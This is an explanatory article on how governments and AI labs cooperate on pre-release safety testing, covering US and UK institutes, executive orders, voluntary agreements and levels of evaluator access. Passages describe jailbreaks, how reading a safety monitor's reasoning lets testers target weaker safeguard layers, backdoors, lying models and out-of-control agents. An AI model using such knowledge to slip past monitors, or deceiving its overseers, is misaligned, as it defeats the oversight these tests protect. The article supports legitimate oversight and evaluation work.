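# How governments and AI companies work together on AI safety, and what is lost when they stop

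## Who takes part, and what does each side need from the other?

Governments and AI companies cooperate on safety by testing new AI models, sharing knowledge about threats, and writing research and technical standards together. In a typical exchange in 2025, OpenAI let the UK government's AI Security Institute attack the protections against biological misuse in two of its products, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, before releasing them. OpenAI says the institute reported more than a dozen weaknesses, and that the company repaired software and retrained filters in response.

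No law required OpenAI to give the team access, and the team could not order the company to fix anything. Most cooperation of this kind rests on voluntary agreements. It mainly concerns catastrophic misuse, such as someone using a model to make a biological or chemical weapon, or to break into the computers that run a hospital or a power grid.

### The vocabulary of a test

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that develop such models go by the name of labs. A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do, for instance whether it can find an unknown flaw in a piece of software or work out why a laboratory procedure failed. Where the worry is misuse, a bare score is of limited use, because a library or a search engine may already offer the same help. Evaluators therefore try to measure *uplift*, the difference between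 what people achieve with the model and what they achieve without it. How to do that well is still an open question: NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft of 24 November, went out for public comment. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Department of Commerce. "SI" is the US government's new abbreviation for AI.)

*Safeguards* are the training, filters, monitoring and account rules that stop people from misusing a model. A *jailbreak* is an input, or a series of them, that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should have blocked. In *red-teaming*, authorized testers try to make a system fail so that its makers can fix it. Much red-teaming of AI models is a search for jailbreaks.

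Capabilities and safeguards need separate tests. When a model refuses a dangerous question, the tester learns that the safeguards held on that attempt, but not how good the answer would have been. To measure capabilities, evaluators ask for a *helpful-only model*, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Only the lab can supply one. *Pre-deployment testing* is any evaluation by outsiders before the lab releases the model, when it can still delay the launch or add a filter. If the lab intends to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, this testing is also the last chance to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation, because nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded.

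### What each side holds

Before release, nobody outside the lab can examine a frontier model without the lab's consent, and after release a customer normally sees only the finished product with its safeguards switched on. The lab also knows how those safeguards work, including which filter reads the question, which reads the answer, and what each has learned to look for. Testers who know the design can go straight to the parts most likely to fail, instead of working by trial and error as attackers without it must. Labs also control the computing power needed to run a large model through thousands of test attempts, and they keep records of what people ask, where misuse may show up well before any agency hears of it.

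Governments know more than AI companies about the people who might misuse AI. Intelligence agencies and national weapons laboratories have studied what hostile states and terrorist groups attempted and where those attempts failed. Much of this information is classified, so company employees cannot see it without a security clearance. Governments also have legal powers that companies lack. A company can close a suspicious account, but the police can find out who was behind it, and a legislature can require disclosure. Governments also have no models to sell, so an official who concludes that a model is too dangerous to release loses no revenue by saying so.

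Suppose a model correctly answers a question about growing a dangerous microbe. Biologists at the AI company can confirm that the answer is correct, but they may be unable to tell whether it matters. If real weapons programs got that far without trouble and failed at a later stage, the answer adds little. The model's advice on the later stage is then the greater concern, though it may look dull to someone who does not know the history. Government specialists who know the history can put their questions to the public product, but when it refuses, they learn nothing about the underlying model. They also cannot simply send the company their questions, because the list would reveal to a weapon-maker where the obstacles are. Working alone, either side could raise an alarm over textbook knowledge or pass a model that provides the help a weapon-maker needs most.

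This argument is strongest for biological and chemical weapons, where governments have most of the relevant experience. It is probably weaker for cyberattacks, because private security firms see many intrusions and an AI company's logs may hold more recent evidence of AI-assisted hacking than an agency's files.

A government can also first learn of a new capability from the lab that built it. The Trump administration had favored a hands-off policy until the spring of 2026. That May, CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, widened its testing agreements. ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) attributes the change partly to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a model so good at finding critical software flaws that the company gave it to a group of American firms but did not release it to the public.

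CAISI has no product to sell, but it is not fully neutral, because it also has a national industry to promote. Its duties, as set out on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring US dominance of international standards. Even good access is of little use to an agency that lacks the staff and computing facilities to take advantage of it. The Federation of American Scientists, in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, judged current US government capacity insufficient for extreme threats from frontier AI and proposed a much larger center with its own high-security computing facilities and specialist staff.

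### The main bodies

CAISI is part of NIST. The Trump administration made it the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and it leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, prioritizing cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. On classified matters it has to work with partners, which NIST lists as the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. CAISI also assesses foreign models, especially Chinese ones, for security flaws and hidden malicious behavior.

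CAISI's British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models from American labs and studies safeguards and the science of evaluation. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Like CAISI, it needs the labs' consent to access unreleased models.

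The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it sees hostile hacking that a standards agency does not. Its AI unit is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. In joint guidance published on 16 October 2026, the NSA unit, CAISI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA asked labs to report incidents with out-of-control AI agents to both the NSA unit and CAISI, as The Vanguard USA reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

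The European Commission's AI Office, founded in 2024, enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act. The Act gives the Commission power to demand documents from a lab, run its own evaluations of a model and impose fines. A lab that sells in Europe cannot end that relationship by withdrawing from an agreement.

The main labs involved are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. They compete, which affects what they will share. For example, a lab may be willing to show a government a filter design that it would never show a rival.

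Third-party evaluators are organizations outside both government and the lab that test models. METR, a nonprofit, measures how long and complicated a task a model can complete by itself, while Irregular, a private company, focuses on cyberattack and defense. Such groups can often hire faster than a ministry, and they have no industrial policy to serve. But they have no legal powers and normally need the lab's permission to test an unreleased model, so a lab that dislikes their work can choose not to invite them back.

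### How the arrangement took shape, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had voluntarily committed to have their AI systems tested internally and externally before release and to share information about risks with governments and one another. The commitments did not create an inspector or any penalties. More companies joined that September.

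President Biden went further on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which contained a reporting duty. The duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. It applied to any company training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, a quantity of computation that few if any models had reached at the time. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies above the line had to tell the Department of Commerce, on a continuing basis:

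- what training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it against intruders
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, and what they had done about the results

The duty gave officials only the lab's own description of its tests, and no right to try the model themselves. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rule. Still, while the order was in force, the government had a legal right to know that a very large model was in training, which no voluntary agreement could guarantee.

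Two days after the order, on 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leaders agreed to link such institutes in an international network. Later that year, the British and American institutes carried out a joint pre-deployment test, according to NIST's news archive.

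The 2024 Republican platform called the order "dangerous" and promised to repeal it, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. After that, no federal rule required a lab to tell the government that it was training a frontier model, or what its own red team had found. The American institute and its voluntary agreements with individual labs survived, so the government could still learn a good deal about a model, provided the lab chose to cooperate.

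Both institutes then dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and put more weight on crime and national security. In the United States, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in a statement quoted in *Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill" Reshapes US AI Governance, Sparks Controversy* (Investing News Network). Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard the next day, found the announcement somewhat contradictory, since Lutnick also wanted AI systems to meet national security standards. The center's work changed less than the language used to describe it. According to the Department of Commerce, it would stay within NIST, continue developing evaluation methods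 with the defense and intelligence agencies, and still test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. But it gave less attention to AI's wider risks to the public, and more of its program went to studying rival countries' models.

NIST started a consortium in 2024 to get advice from companies and universities on measuring AI safety. It grew from about 200 members to about 280, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that NIST had published no record of its meetings or accomplishments. On 29 May 2026, NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name. Four days later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which introduced a classified threshold for the cyber capabilities of frontier models.

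The latest renaming came from the president's dislike of the word "artificial". On 29 September 2026 he signed order 14434 (The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, 2026), which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits (order text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*).

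In AI research, "superintelligence" usually means a system far beyond human ability. But MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* explains that the order defines "super intelligence" (SI) as the same technologies covered by the existing statutory definition of AI. An "SI system" in an American document of late 2026 may therefore be an ordinary chatbot.

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters used the new name on 12 October in a report that CNA published as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Agencies do not have to rewrite existing contracts, regulations or presidential orders to use the new name, so a lab's agreement with the center may still carry either of its two earlier names.

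## What have companies and governments agreed to?

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI made the US government's first testing agreements with individual labs. Each agreed to give the center now called CAISI "access to major new models" before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. In return, the labs got an outside test before launch. The agreements did not cover other frontier developers. They also did not provide for any public account of the testing, so everyone else depended on what the government and the lab chose to publish.

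The current versions of both agreements are memorandums of understanding (MOUs), written statements of intended cooperation that usually create no enforceable duty. If a lab stopped sending models, the center would have no obvious way to make it resume. The labs also could not make the center finish a test before a launch date.

### Britain's memorandum with Google DeepMind

The British government also works through memorandums. On 11 December 2025, it published the full text of *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), from DSIT, the department to which UK AISI belongs. The memorandum runs for 36 months. Most importantly, Google DeepMind agreed to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The company also agreed to do joint safety research and to exchange technical information more closely with the institute, including signs that AI progress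 is speeding up.

The memorandum does not specify whether access begins before release, how long it lasts, whether the institute gets a helpful-only model, or who may see or publish the results. The American agreements of 2024 at least specified access before release. Firmer terms may exist elsewhere, since the memorandum allows for "existing or future binding agreements" between the two sides, and a separate contract could cover confidentiality or timing.

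Only part of the document is about testing. Google DeepMind will also seek to develop a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum, give British scientists priority access to its scientific models, and explore offering Gemini to government departments. The government commits no money, and taking part gives the company no advantage in bidding for public contracts. The company does gain a closer relationship with a government that may use its products.

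The memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding" and sets no penalty for either side. Because it covers more than testing, a company that withdrew from testing would strain the rest of the relationship, which may make the testing harder to drop quietly. Ministers may also be reluctant to press a company whose help they want in schools and laboratories.

### The American agreements of May 2026

In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release, further assessment afterwards, and joint research. By then, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. It did not break the figure down, so outsiders cannot tell how many of those evaluations came early enough to influence a launch.

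Labs frequently give the center models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part in the testing, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of officials who specialize in AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. The labs receive information and suggestions for improving their products, and decide for themselves what to do with them.

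CAISI also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson said the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The center's announcement summarizes the new terms but doesn't reproduce them, so readers can't compare the old wording with the new.

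A fairly wide group of officials may therefore see results, but the public sees little. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that gave an intelligence agency the leading role in reviewing models' cyber capabilities. The government published it in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design a review process. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA led the work. NIST had a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI.

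The process starts with a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. Officials use it to set the threshold above which a model counts as a *covered frontier model*. Because only cyber capabilities count, a model that was mediocre at hacking but gave excellent advice on growing a pathogen would fall below the threshold, and the government could test it only through CAISI's separate agreements.

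The next step is to designate models. The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and others. Because the phrase comes right after the words about setting the threshold, it is unclear whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides which models cross it. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, reads it the second way, with the director making the final designation. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building qualifies.

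For a covered model, the developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The order sets no minimum. Section 3 leaves officials to work out the conditions of access with developers, which cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure.

The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. The purpose is to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. For example, a power company can use the model to find holes in its own systems before attackers have the same tool. Another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might get access to covered models, but it sets no criteria for choosing among them.

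Section 3 of the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, and a lab that does not take part does not violate the order. The order also creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the government in court, so a lab whose secrets leaked during a review would have to rely on another law or a contract.

### A release calendar

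Suppose a lab plans to give a new model, Kestrel, to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public four weeks later. If both sides follow the order, the calendar might look like this:

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the order fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | The lab asks whether Kestrel is a covered frontier model | Nothing; the lab decides whether and when to ask |
| 18 January | The government answers that it is | The classified threshold, but no deadline for an answer |
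| 30 January | Government access begins | The earliest start, 30 days before release to partners |
| February | The lab and the government choose trusted partners | A joint choice, with no stated criteria |
| 1 March | Partners receive Kestrel | Nothing; the lab sets the date |
| 29 March | The public receives Kestrel | Nothing; the lab sets the date |

On this calendar, the government gets the model 58 days before the public does. Press reports often count the 30 days back from public release instead, as Forlini (2026) did in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. By that count, the government's access to Kestrel would begin on 27 February, only two days before the partners received it.

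The order sets no deadline for the designation, which could also shorten the review. If officials needed until 20 February to decide that Kestrel was covered, they would have nine days left to review it. They would presumably need to run the benchmark on a version of the model before deciding, but the order does not specify how they would get that early access.

If testers found a serious problem on 25 February, they could ask the lab to wait, but the order gives them no power to require it. If Kestrel had scored below the threshold, the lab could have followed its own schedule from the start, though CAISI might still have tested the model under a separate agreement.

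OpenAI staged a release in a similar way before the process was ready. It previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June 2026, at the government's request, and released it more widely on 9 July.

### The unpublished framework

The order told officials to design a *voluntary framework*, which was meant to supply the details missing from the order itself. On 3 August, the White House said officials had completed it by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller companies, as Forlini reported. In *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way.

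The White House planned to show the details of its AI framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Outsiders could not learn whether a foreign government might count as a trusted partner, which matters for UK AISI's access to American models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, raised the possibility that the framework prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework was still unpublished when he wrote on 13 October.

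A month earlier, on 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* had also reported that the framework was unpublished, with no indication of when it might be released. Neither the government nor a company has to release the results of a review or disclose that one took place. The public learns about participation from people who choose to disclose it, such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

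Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and then went to court (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The first response was 132 pages long, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of substance blacked out.

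On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any part of another 30 records, 60 pages in all. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. The government's list of the records at least showed that the framework is short. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an account of the list on the little-known news site Bot Mutiny, describes a seven-page Word document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July.

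The government cited three exemptions for those seven pages: one for classified information, one for information that other laws keep secret, and one mainly for internal deliberations and privileged legal advice. The classification claim seems to conflict with the remarks of a White House official, who defended the decision not to publish by telling Axios in August that the administration did not have to "broadcast" things to everyone merely because they were unclassified. Perhaps only some passages are classified, or officials classified the document later. The government says it cannot separate out any part for release.

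### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord.

The accord is about how companies police themselves. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers of control:

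- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes them when they do not
- outside auditors who make their own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that reads the audit reports and enforces repairs

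None of these layers requires a company to give government testers a model or to publish an audit. The reports go to the company's own directors. The government offers no classified expertise or technical help under the four layers, but it does give the companies official backing for an alternative to regulation. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Trump described the arrangement as "self-policing".

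The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might still take action against a company that misled the public about its audits, because existing law already lets it act against deceptive business practices. The FTC has opened an investigation into several AI companies.

Administration officials met the signatories again on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing the internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim to" have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. These dates make the promise easier to check, although the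 companies still set the standards and choose the auditors.

### Who should set the threshold, and who should apply it?

The accord leaves in place the classified review under Executive Order 14409, including the NSA director's disputed role in it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Dangerous models escape review if the director sets the threshold too high, and no qualified outsider is in a position to catch the mistake. If the threshold is too low, labs hand over valuable models unnecessarily.

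The NSA also has an interest in using the models whose dangers it judges. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. This interest need not bias the NSA's judgment, but it adds to the case for a second opinion.

Liu proposes that the Department of Defense have federally funded research and development centers independently assess AI labs' models. These centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, do research for federal agencies under long-term contracts. The contracts restrict outside work, so the centers do not depend on money from the labs whose models they would assess. Federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, much as they do when they approve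 cloud services for government use. Liu also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does.

An extra assessor would take time and money. Liu considers the cost manageable because the centers already have defense contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Time may be the harder problem because a review can take at most 30 days. The centers could save time if they checked the benchmark in advance and did not have to repeat every test.

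The proposal would make the assessors more independent of the labs than of the government. The Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would pay them. Engineers at Lincoln Laboratory could well catch a badly designed test, but they might find it harder to tell their sponsor that it had exempted a model for the wrong reasons.

Liu's objection is weaker if the order gives the director only the power to set the threshold. But in that case, the order names no one to apply the threshold to individual models.

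### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep some tests secret. A published cyber benchmark would show hostile states which attacks American officials worry about. It would also let a developer train a model to score just below the threshold while leaving it nearly as dangerous. The White House has argued that national security tests can contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

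Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* agrees that some technical detail should stay classified, but proposes a public threshold alongside the secret tests, such as an amount of computing power or a level of general capability. A developer whose model reached the threshold would know to expect a review without learning what was in the test. Ropes & Gray pointed out that, at present, developers may not know in advance whether their models are covered. Nobody outside the process can currently comment on the criteria either.

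The argument for secrecy is much weaker for the framework's administrative terms. An attacker would usually learn little from rules about who must sign a nondisclosure agreement or how officials choose a trusted partner. Those rules would be much more useful to a small lab, since companies outside the briefings have to decide whether to join the program without having read its terms. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' fears that the government was quietly giving some companies a head start.

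Developers abroad have another worry, because joining would mean giving an unreleased model to an American spy agency for tests they cannot inspect.

People who disagree about much else have objected to the secrecy. The Cato Institute (2026), which generally opposes regulation, complained that the public would not learn the criteria, which companies were covered or who the trusted partners were. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling". Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in Protect Democracy's suit, warned of corruption and of mistakes that more openness could have prevented.

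### The case for voluntary terms

The simplest argument for voluntary terms is that a president cannot legally create a licensing system by order without some basis in a law passed by Congress. Executive Order 14409 does not cite such a law. An article in Just Security argued that the courts would immediately block any attempt to impose licensing without one. Unless Congress passed new legislation, agreements were therefore the main way to get broad access before release.

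Agreements are also quick to change. CAISI said it drafted its 2026 agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI, and it renegotiated the earlier ones without waiting for Congress. The administration also argues that burdensome rules would slow American companies down.

According to the Congressional Research Service, a voluntary review could miss something important if a major developer declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short. An agreement cannot fix the first problem, because it does not bind a developer that refuses to join.

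Other critics doubt the terms are really voluntary. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI released a limited preview of GPT-5.6.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the order had in effect created an involuntary preapproval system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* made a similar argument and said that OpenAI must have taken note of what happened to Anthropic. That is a plausible guess about motive, but OpenAI mentioned only the government's request in its own statement. Ropes & Gray had expected milder pressure, in which companies that stayed out would risk their reputations once competitors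 joined.

The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to define in law when a president may restrict a model, require disclosure when that happens, and let the company challenge the decision in court.

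## How does a government test of an unreleased model work?

The voluntary agreements leave most practical details open, so a government institute and a lab settle them test by test. They first agree on what to test and how the testers will access the model. The testers then measure what the model can do, usually on a helpful-only version, and separately try to break the safeguards. They report their findings to the lab, which decides what to fix, and they may attack the repaired system again. The last step is deciding whether to tell the public about the test. These stages overlap, and a safeguard test can continue for months after a product goes on sale.

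### Agreeing on the question, the version and the time

For a test of a few weeks, the government and the company need a narrower question than whether the model is dangerous. They might ask whether it can take over a small company's network unaided, or whether anyone can find a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets past the safeguards on a range of forbidden questions. Testers need a helpful-only model to answer the first question and a model with all its safeguards running to answer the second.

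OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the product, says that in part of the testing, government testers attacked the biological safeguards using specific queries supplied by OpenAI. This makes scoring easier because everyone knows in advance which answers should never appear, but the test covers only the dangers on the company's list.

The government and the lab also have to choose which version of the model to test, since labs keep changing a model until its release. Testers who start early may examine a version that differs from the one customers get, while those who start late have little time.

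Government testers often have very little time with a model before its launch. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which labs can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). UK AISI received an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, seven days before the launch. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, took that date from Anthropic's own report and found that private evaluators had similar periods. SecureBio had eight days with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

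Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can run their existing tests and find obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model, or repeat a test that broke down. Longer testing periods take up more of the lab's staff time and may delay the launch.

### What each kind of access reveals

| What the testers get | What it helps them find | What they still can't see |
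|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether an attack works on the system that customers use | The ability behind a refusal |
| An early version | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, while the lab can still delay the launch | The effect of later changes |
| A helpful-only model | What the model can do, and how harmful a jailbroken answer would be | Whether the safeguards would have stopped it |
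| Safeguard prototypes and design documents | Gaps between one layer of protection and the next | How a filter judges a particular message |
| Live classifier scores | How close a blocked attempt came to getting through | Why the filter gave that score |
| The monitor's written reasoning | Which requests a monitor misunderstands, and how | Whatever the written reasoning leaves out |
| The weights and internal activity | Hidden abilities, and failures that ordinary questions rarely trigger | How the lab trained the model, and on what data |

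An example helps explain the middle rows. ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, had two automatic layers of protection against biological misuse in addition to the model's training to refuse. The first layer, a *classifier* (a program that sorts text into categories), checked whether a conversation concerned biology. If it did, the second layer, a reasoning model called the monitor, assessed whether the content was too dangerous to show. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless.

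When this system blocks an outsider's question, the outsider can't tell whether the model, the classifier or the monitor blocked it. A tester who can read the monitor's reasoning can see which layer reacted and what triggered it, and can then move on to a part that looks weaker.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies three coarser categories from computer security to AI. With *black-box* access, testers send inputs and see outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to different words. With *white-box* access, testers can see everything inside the model and retrain it. The paper adds a fourth category, *outside-the-box* access, which covers information about how the company built and tested the system, including its code, training data and internal test results.

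Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough because there are too many possible inputs to try, so testers have to guess which ones matter. They could easily miss a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Queries also don't let testers examine a filter separately from the model it protects. And if the developer knows the test questions, it can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

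With white-box access, testers can calculate how a small change in the input would alter the output, which lets them search for failures systematically instead of by trial and error. They can also *fine-tune* the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. This can bring out abilities that the model has but does not normally show. The lab can allow all of this without handing over a copy of the weights, by keeping them on its own servers and letting testers run their analyses through an interface. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access.

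By these definitions, government access in 2025 was shallower than it sounds. Charnock and colleagues count early versions, helpful-only models and the option of switching filters off as black-box access, because the testers still see only outputs. Seeing how a filter responds to each message counts as grey-box access. OpenAI and Anthropic published lists of what they gave the institutes, and neither list includes weights, internal activity or fine-tuning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to model internals, source code and training data as "currently highly limited" for third-party evaluators generally.

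*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access, which lets auditors query a model, is the minimum for an informative audit. It also defends this access as having advantages: the results show how the system would behave in use, the same method works on any model, and the company exposes less. This is compatible with the case for deeper access, since the paper leaves open when auditors need more.

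In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure what deeper access adds. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and compared their results on three tasks. They varied how deep each auditor's access to the model was, how many queries it got, and how large its network was.

- In the first, the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access.
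- The second task was to detect a developer who had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Here, access to the model's internals was decisive.
- The third was to detect lies by four large language models. The first hidden layer the auditor could see made the crucial difference, while more queries and a larger auditor helped modestly. On kinds of lies that the auditor had not trained on, deeper access did not always help.

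Goyal and colleagues conclude that the three resources are partly interchangeable. If a company refuses to show a model's internals, an auditor might bargain for more queries instead. That is useful advice for an institute with no power to demand anything. However, none of the three tasks involved dangerous capabilities or jailbreaks, and the first two used small models built for the experiment. The second result also suggests that more queries are a poor substitute for access to internals when checking whether a company is reporting honestly, which is when a government would least want to depend on the company.

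Deeper access creates risks for the lab. Testers who can fine-tune a model and study its filters accumulate a collection of working attacks, which would be dangerous if it leaked. Evaluators who work with several labs might also accidentally pass one company's methods to another. Charnock and colleagues think that labs can manage most of these risks with measures from other industries, such as temporary accounts, nondisclosure agreements, secure reading rooms and logs of who opened which file. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) also argues that the longer companies and regulators put off strong requirements for outside evaluation, the harder it will be to change poor practices later.

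### Keeping the model and the questions secret

Testers also need to keep their questions secret. A good set of unpublished questions loses much of its value once a lab has seen it, because the lab may train its next model on the answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that companies often decline to guarantee that they won't train on evaluation data. The problem is worse for classified questions about weapons.

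Normally, one side has to trust the other. The testers can send their questions to the lab's servers and rely on a promise that nobody will store them, or the lab can send the model's weights to the testers and rely on them to keep the weights secure. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect the testers' secrets especially poorly.

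On 27 March 2026, CAISI announced a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for organizations that want to analyze each other's data without seeing it. The aim is to make rigorous evaluation possible even when the model, the data or the test has to stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The work will use OpenMined's program PySyft. NIST plans to use the results in voluntary standards and in measuring AI's effects on workers' productivity, among other things.

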